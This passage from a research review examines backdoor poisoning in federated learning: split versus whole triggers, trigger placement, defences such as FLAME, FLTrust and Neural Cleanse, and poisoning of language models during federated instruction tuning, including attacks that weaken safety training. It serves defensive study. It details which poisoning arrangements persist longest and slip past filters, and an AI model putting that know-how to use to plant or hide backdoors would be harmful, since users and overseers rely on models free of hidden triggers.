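Some evidence does survive. Without the scaling to length 1 that the experiments used, the score is linear in the update, so the server can calculate a round's total from the sum:

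$$\sum_i \big\langle \nabla\ell(w_t;\hat z),\ \Delta_{i,t}\big\rangle = \Big\langle \nabla\ell(w_t;\hat z),\ \sum_i \Delta_{i,t}\Big\rangle .$$

This can show the rounds in which the model moved towards the mistake. If the server selects different clients each time and records its selections, it could look for clients that appear unusually often in those rounds. This doesn't work when every hospital takes part in every round, because they all appear equally often.

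*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) monitors the losses that clients report, without using their gradients. In its test, the method identified the malicious client because it began to report abnormal losses. A client that trained on poisoned data but reported plausible losses might go unnoticed.

*VeilFL* (2026) considers anonymous participation, in which a service's operator accepts updates only from registered clients but doesn't learn which of them joined a round. If several updates are rejected, the operator can't tell whether several clients each made one mistake or one client tried repeatedly. *VeilFL* adds accountability in stages to an existing check on the size of hidden updates. A poisoned update within the size limit would still pass.

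*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) addresses a related problem, finding out who leaked a model. It gives up some anonymity so that the server knows which client received which copy. Tracing poison may not require the server to see clients' updates. If clients secret-share their updates among several servers, as in Prio, those servers could keep the shares and compute the scores together, much as UTrace does with gradients. They would reveal only the scores, but would have to store every client's shares for as long as someone might report a harmful prediction.

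## Extra attackers or the split itself: the controlled comparison of 2026

An attacker who uses four clients instead of one changes how the poison is arranged and may also add more of it. The 2020 experiments on split triggers changed both at once, because the four clients with one piece each also had more updates and poisoned samples than the single client with the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues found that none of the nineteen studies in their survey had compared a split trigger with a whole one held by the same clients, so they ran that comparison.

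Research on defences had the same problem. The 2026 study also examined fifteen peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 that used the 2020 attack as a test case. Four did not report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight did not state whether those clients joined every round or only when the server randomly selected them. None measured whether a single piece of the trigger still worked after the defence was applied.

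### One change at a time

Lian and colleagues repeated the training with the same clients, data and random selection, and changed only what the attackers did. Each version is an *arm* of the experiment. The table gives the main arms, with budgets relative to arm B.

| Arm | Compromised clients | Trigger on each poisoned sample | Malicious updates | Poisoned samples | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
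| A | 1 | Whole | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 4 | Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | One of four pieces | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| D | 4 | Two of four pieces | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B-q4 | 4 | Whole | 1 | 1/4 | About 1/4 |

The older papers compared C with A. Arm B divides that difference into two parts:

$$C - A = \underbrace{(B - A)}_{\text{resource effect}} + \underbrace{(C - B)}_{\text{composition effect}}.$$

The *resource effect* is the change from adding attackers who all use the whole trigger, and the *composition effect* is the change from splitting the trigger among those same attackers. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the ResNet-18 network, for example, the backdoor worked on 51.5% of inputs in arm A, 87.0% in B and 86.4% in C. The extra attackers raised the success rate by 35.5 points and splitting the trigger lowered it by 0.6, which left the split attack 34.9 points ahead of the lone attacker.

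C and B are *update-matched*, meaning they have the same number of malicious updates and poisoned samples and the same weight in the average. But each poisoned sample in C carries only a quarter of the trigger. B-q4 puts the whole trigger on a quarter as many samples, so C and B-q4 are *pixel-matched*.

The server drew ten clients per round from a pool of 100 with uneven mixtures of classes. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with honest clients only. In a second version, all four attackers took part in each of 20 rounds. Both versions gave arm B an expected 80 malicious updates. Lian and colleagues ran 510 trainings in the main experiment, with settings fixed in advance, and added 365 after seeing the results, for a total of 875. They repeated each setting with five *seeds*, or sets of random choices.

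### More attackers, same trigger

The table shows average success rates when the server drew clients at random.

| Dataset and network | A, end of attack | B, end of attack | C, end of attack | A, 100 rounds later | B, 100 rounds later | C, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100% | 81.6% | 97.5% | 100% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 18.4% | 67.3% | 29.0% |
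| Fashion, fully connected | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Fashion, convolutional | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% | 19.0% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% |

Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate for every random seed in every setting where Lian and colleagues measured the effect. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 points in the main experiment and reached 83.4 points in a later test with 14 attackers.

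The composition effect is less consistent. Splitting the trigger helped slightly on the fully connected networks, hurt on CIFAR-10, and seems to have hurt badly on the two small convolutional networks, with losses of up to 56.1 points. But the researchers had chosen the amount of local training for malicious clients based on arm B, and at that amount the models often failed to learn the split trigger at all. When each arm used the best of three amounts, the split trigger did slightly better, by 0.8 points on Fashion and 1.7 on MNIST at the end of the attack, and by 4.9 and 8.7 points 100 rounds later.

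Where the 2026 study treats the two arms as equally tuned, the composition effect lies between −16.5 and +18.5 points. This description is a little generous, because the study tried other amounts of training only for the two small networks. Elsewhere, both arms used a value chosen for the whole trigger, which may still put the split at a disadvantage. The study did not retune the lone attacker either. The largest resource effects, 64.6 and 83.4 points, come from the convolutional network on Fashion, where longer local training helped the split arm enormously and might have helped the lone attacker too.

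The 14-attacker test is also relevant to the attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in which each of 14 clients holds a different combination of pieces of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of attackers from one to 14, all using the whole trigger, added 48.7 points at the end of the attack and 58.2 after the honest rounds. Giving each of the 14 a different combination of pieces instead added another 1.0 and 9.1 points.

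### The schedule of 2020

The claim that split triggers last longer came from a schedule in which attackers send enlarged updates one after another. Lian and colleagues also recreated this schedule, using CIFAR-10, and added an arm in which a single attacker with the whole trigger sends four such updates. In every arm, the backdoor worked on 90% to 98% of inputs right after the last malicious update.

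After 100 honest rounds, the split attack was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had sent one update, so the original advantage reappeared. But four clients that each used the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker, and they beat the split attack with every random seed. A single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four clients.

The split attack trailed the four whole-trigger clients by 12.8 points on average and the lone attacker with four updates by 6.7. An attacker whose single client sends four updates would have gained nothing by recruiting three more clients and splitting the trigger. The comparison used one dataset and one network, and the researchers kept their own learning rates instead of those from 2020, so it is a partial replication.

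### The same samples in one client or in four

An attacker can also leave the trigger whole and divide the poisoned *samples* among clients. Arms A and B-q4 come closest to testing this. Both use the same trigger and, on average, the same number of poisoned samples, which one client holds in A and four hold in B-q4. Lian and colleagues don't compare the two directly, but they compare each with B on the same seeds, so subtracting one average from the other gives the average difference between A and B-q4.

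| Setting | B minus A | B minus B-q4 | B-q4 minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, end of attack | 35.5 | 6.4 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 rounds later | 36.0 | 8.2 | 27.8 |
| Fashion, convolutional, end of attack | 64.6 | 23.6 | 41.0 |
| Fashion, convolutional, 100 rounds later | 60.3 | 32.0 | 28.3 |

Dividing the samples among four clients raised the success rate by roughly 28 to 41 points. The published ranges imply that after the honest rounds the four clients were at least 8 points ahead in every seed.

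This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the poison, because the four clients also submitted four times as many malicious updates, with four times the total weight. In federated averaging, though, splitting normally brings this increase, since an attacker who moves poison into another client also gains that client's update and its weight in the average.

Moving poisoned samples between clients leaves the average update unchanged only when each client takes a single gradient step. Here the malicious clients trained for several passes, and a client may learn a backdoor nearly as well from a quarter of the samples. Let $g(s)$ be how far an update with $s$ poisoned samples moves the model towards the backdoor, with $g(0) = 0$. Four clients contribute $4\,g(s/4)$, which is more than $g(s)$ if each additional sample adds less than the one before. Timing probably helps as well, because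 the backdoor has less time to fade between attacks when the server draws at least one of four attackers in about 35% of rounds, rather than a lone attacker in 10%.

Neither explanation applies to private joint training, where servers train on the combined data, so dividing the samples should not make the backdoor stronger there. Lian and colleagues did not test B-q4 against any defence, so their results do not show whether the smaller share of poisoned data in each client also made its updates harder to filter.

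### What a split trigger teaches the model

The 2020 paper showed a digit that the poisoned model misclassified only when all four pieces were present. Lian and colleagues tested every subset of the pieces on 60 models per arm to find out whether models generally learn such a combination.

Models trained on separate pieces of the trigger mostly don't need the whole trigger. In these models, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. One piece alone worked on at least 80% of inputs in 19 of the 60 split-trained models and in none of the others. But no model in any arm met the standard for needing the whole trigger, which was that the whole trigger worked at least 80% of the time while every smaller subset worked at most 20% of the time.

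Split training therefore produces several triggers that each work to some extent, because each compromised client teaches the model that its own piece of the pattern is enough. As a result, an attacker may not need to reproduce the whole pattern later.

Overlapping pieces made the backdoor last longer. In arm D, where each client held two neighbouring pieces, the success rate on CIFAR-10 after the honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than with separate pieces. This rate was about as high as with the whole trigger, although the samples carried half as many trigger pixels.

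### Where the pieces are

The original trigger is four short bars close together in one corner of the image. When Lian and colleagues moved the same bars to the four corners, splitting began to help. The table gives the composition effect after 100 honest rounds.

| Dataset and network | Bars close together | Bars in the four corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
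| Grayscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |

In the corner layout, the split trigger beat the whole one in every seed of these four settings. With the bars a moderate distance apart, the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was +3.8, between the two extremes. In that setting, moving the bars raised the whole trigger's success by only 2.3 points but the split trigger's by 28.5.

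The cause is still unclear because the corner layout changes both the distance between the bars and their position in the image, and the researchers did not test the two separately. On the small convolutional networks, the split trigger again did far worse in the corners, by up to 63 points at the end of the attack. Those runs used the short local training that had put the split trigger at a disadvantage before, and nobody repeated them with longer training.

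The 2020 paper was wrong about its own layout, at least on photographs, but splitting a trigger can help. It helps less than recruiting more clients, and the effect depends on a choice that most papers do not discuss.

### The same attackers against defences

Lian and colleagues ran arms B, C and D against Multi-Krum, which drops updates far from the rest, and three other defences. The simplest shortens long updates and adds random noise to the average. *FLAME*, from 2022, groups the updates by direction, keeps the main group, and then applies the same two steps.

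*FLTrust*, from 2021, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own. The server trains on it to obtain a reference update $u_0$ and combines the clients' updates $u_i$ as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i c_i}\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i, \qquad c_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(u_i, u_0)\big).$$

An update that points away from the reference gets no weight, and all others are rescaled to the reference's length before weighting. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at the end of the attack.

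| Defence | Success, whole trigger (B) | Success, split trigger (C) | Malicious updates accepted, B | Malicious updates accepted, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortening and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

Splitting the trigger did not help the malicious updates get past the defenses. On MNIST and Fashion, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all kept the attack's success rate below 3% in every arm. Multi-Krum also discarded honest clients' updates, since it dropped two of the ten updates in each round and an average round contained only 0.4 malicious ones.

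A team that tested FLAME only against the split attack would report an attack success rate of 8.8%, but the same four clients reach 27.7% with an ordinary trigger. Testing only against the split attack, which is supposedly more advanced, would therefore make the defence look stronger than it is.

Lian and colleagues did not test FoolsGold or the geometric median, the defences that provided the 2020 evidence for stealth. This is an important gap because FoolsGold is the defence that different pieces are most likely to evade. They also ran the four defences they did test only on bars close together, not on the corner layout.

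Other methods repair the finished model. *Neural Cleanse*, from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label $y$, it looks for a small mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that make the model $f$ give that label to any image $x$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\ y\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. A label that needs an unusually small mask probably has a backdoor. The defender then adds the reconstructed pattern to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model to ignore it.

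| CIFAR-10 network and layout | Whole trigger, before and after | Split trigger, before and after | Best single piece of the split trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% | 4.2% |
| VGG-11, close together | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% | 11.2% |

The researchers had worried that a repair might remove the whole trigger but leave a working piece. This did not happen in any model, although on VGG-11 the best piece was slightly more effective than the complete pattern afterward. The corner layout was again the exception. Its split backdoor led the whole one by only 7.1 points on average before the repair, but by 13.0 to 47.7 points after it, depending on the seed. The repair also lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Two simpler repairs, retraining briefly on clean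 images with or without first removing inactive parts of the network, left the backdoors almost untouched.

A defence test should therefore include the same attackers with a whole trigger, pieces placed far apart, and success rates for single pieces.

### How firm the results are

With five seeds, even a result that is the same in every seed is weak evidence by the usual statistical standard, because if the effect were zero, all five differences would still have the same sign with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 6.25\%$. The resource effect is convincing because it has the same sign in every seed of 30 comparisons, even if the comparisons are not independent. The corner results are based on fewer settings.

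They also come from the 365 runs added later, as do the pixel-matched arms, the 2020 schedule and Neural Cleanse. Lian and colleagues call these runs exploratory. They repeated all the CIFAR-10 runs with defences because an early bug in the handling of the networks' internal statistics had spoiled them. The correction raised the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted from about 26% to about 60%, so such figures can depend heavily on the implementation. The paper is a November 2026 preprint, and other groups have not had time to check it.

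All the experiments use small image patches and either 4 or 14 attackers, and all except the tests of defences use plain averaging. The ranking of the two effects could differ for attacks that optimise their triggers or coordinate their updates.

### Language models with several data owners

Organisations can also tune a language model together. In *federated instruction tuning*, each client trains on its own examples of requests and good answers. To save computation, clients usually freeze the original model and exchange only an *adapter*, a much smaller set of added parameters.

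*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which every client is honest but some have collected poisoned examples from public sources. The experiments used ten clients and models with seven billion parameters. When 10% of the examples at each affected client were poisoned, the backdoor's success rate rose from under 1% with one affected client to over 60% with four.

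Like the 2020 experiment, this one changes the number of affected clients and the total amount of poison together, because four affected clients hold four times as much poison as one. Another result is more informative. With poison at all ten clients, a share of 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%, using half as much poison in total as the four-client case. The comparison is rough because the published figures are only lower bounds, but it fits the advantage of B-q4 over A.

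The abstract overstates the results when it calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat. Krum and *FreqFed*, which filters updates by their frequency components, kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. Both failed beyond that point, as expected from their assumptions. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) covers clients that are themselves malicious and teach the model to refuse requests on chosen topics. Refusals increased as the share of these clients rose from 1% to 20%, which is again a resource effect.

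A check inside each client loses power because it has less data to work with. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with GraCeFul, which groups training examples by their gradients to separate poisoned ones from clean ones. GraCeFul works well on a large pool, but after the researchers divided a set of questions among ten clients, each with 10% poison, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples. The share of poison was the same everywhere, so the loss came from the smaller datasets alone.

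Their remedy, ProtegoFed, pools a little information:

1. Each client groups its examples and sends the server the centre of its largest group.
2. The server groups these centres and returns the centre of the largest group to everyone.
3. Each client groups its examples again and keeps those that fall into the same group as the returned centre.

With 25 clients, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean each left the rate above 90% in at least 12 of them. In ProtegoFed's least accurate case, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. The method relies on every client to run the filter and discard what it finds, so it protects honest data owners whose data is contaminated but does not stop an attacker who controls one.

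*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the idea behind FoolsGold to defend against malicious clients. In tests with ten clients, up to four of them compromised, honest updates differed widely while malicious ones were similar. The server links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and excludes those with unusual positions in the resulting network. Five backdoors that made one of the models produce negative answers had success rates of 44% to 92% under plain averaging, 49% to 88% under FLAME, and zero under FedGraph.

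FLAME did much better in the image experiments, but an average round there contained only 0.4 malicious updates out of ten, compared with up to four in the language-model experiments, so the comparison does not show that language models are harder to protect. The claim that FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10% is too strong, because one backdoor designed to produce harmful answers still worked 21% of the time. FedGraph probably also shares FoolsGold's weakness against clients that learn different things.

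Under plain averaging, the attacks meant to unlock harmful answers worked about as often without the trigger as with it, so they weakened the model's safety training but hardly created a backdoor. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* presents an attack designed to weaken safety training, in which malicious clients generate the harmful training data automatically.

### A near-constant number of documents

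Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on a separate question, how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a large model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

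They found the same pattern when they tuned finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 changed the number of poisoned examples needed very little.

When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the model needed more of them for the attack to succeed. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but leave this for further work. That explanation would fit the advantage of B-q4 over A, since B-q4 spread the same poisoned samples over four times as many updates.

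These models were trained centrally, however, and a count that is enough there may not be enough under federated averaging, where honest clients' updates dilute each malicious one. The behaviours were also simple, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor.

The finding applies more directly to private joint training, which combines all the data. If the required number of poisoned records stays the same while datasets grow, a per-owner check loses power even when one owner holds all the poisoned records. In the hospital example, the attacker had to divide 250 poisoned scans among ten hospitals to reduce the excess at each to 2.5 standard deviations. A single owner with 500,000 records could hold all 250 with the same excess of 2.5 standard deviations.
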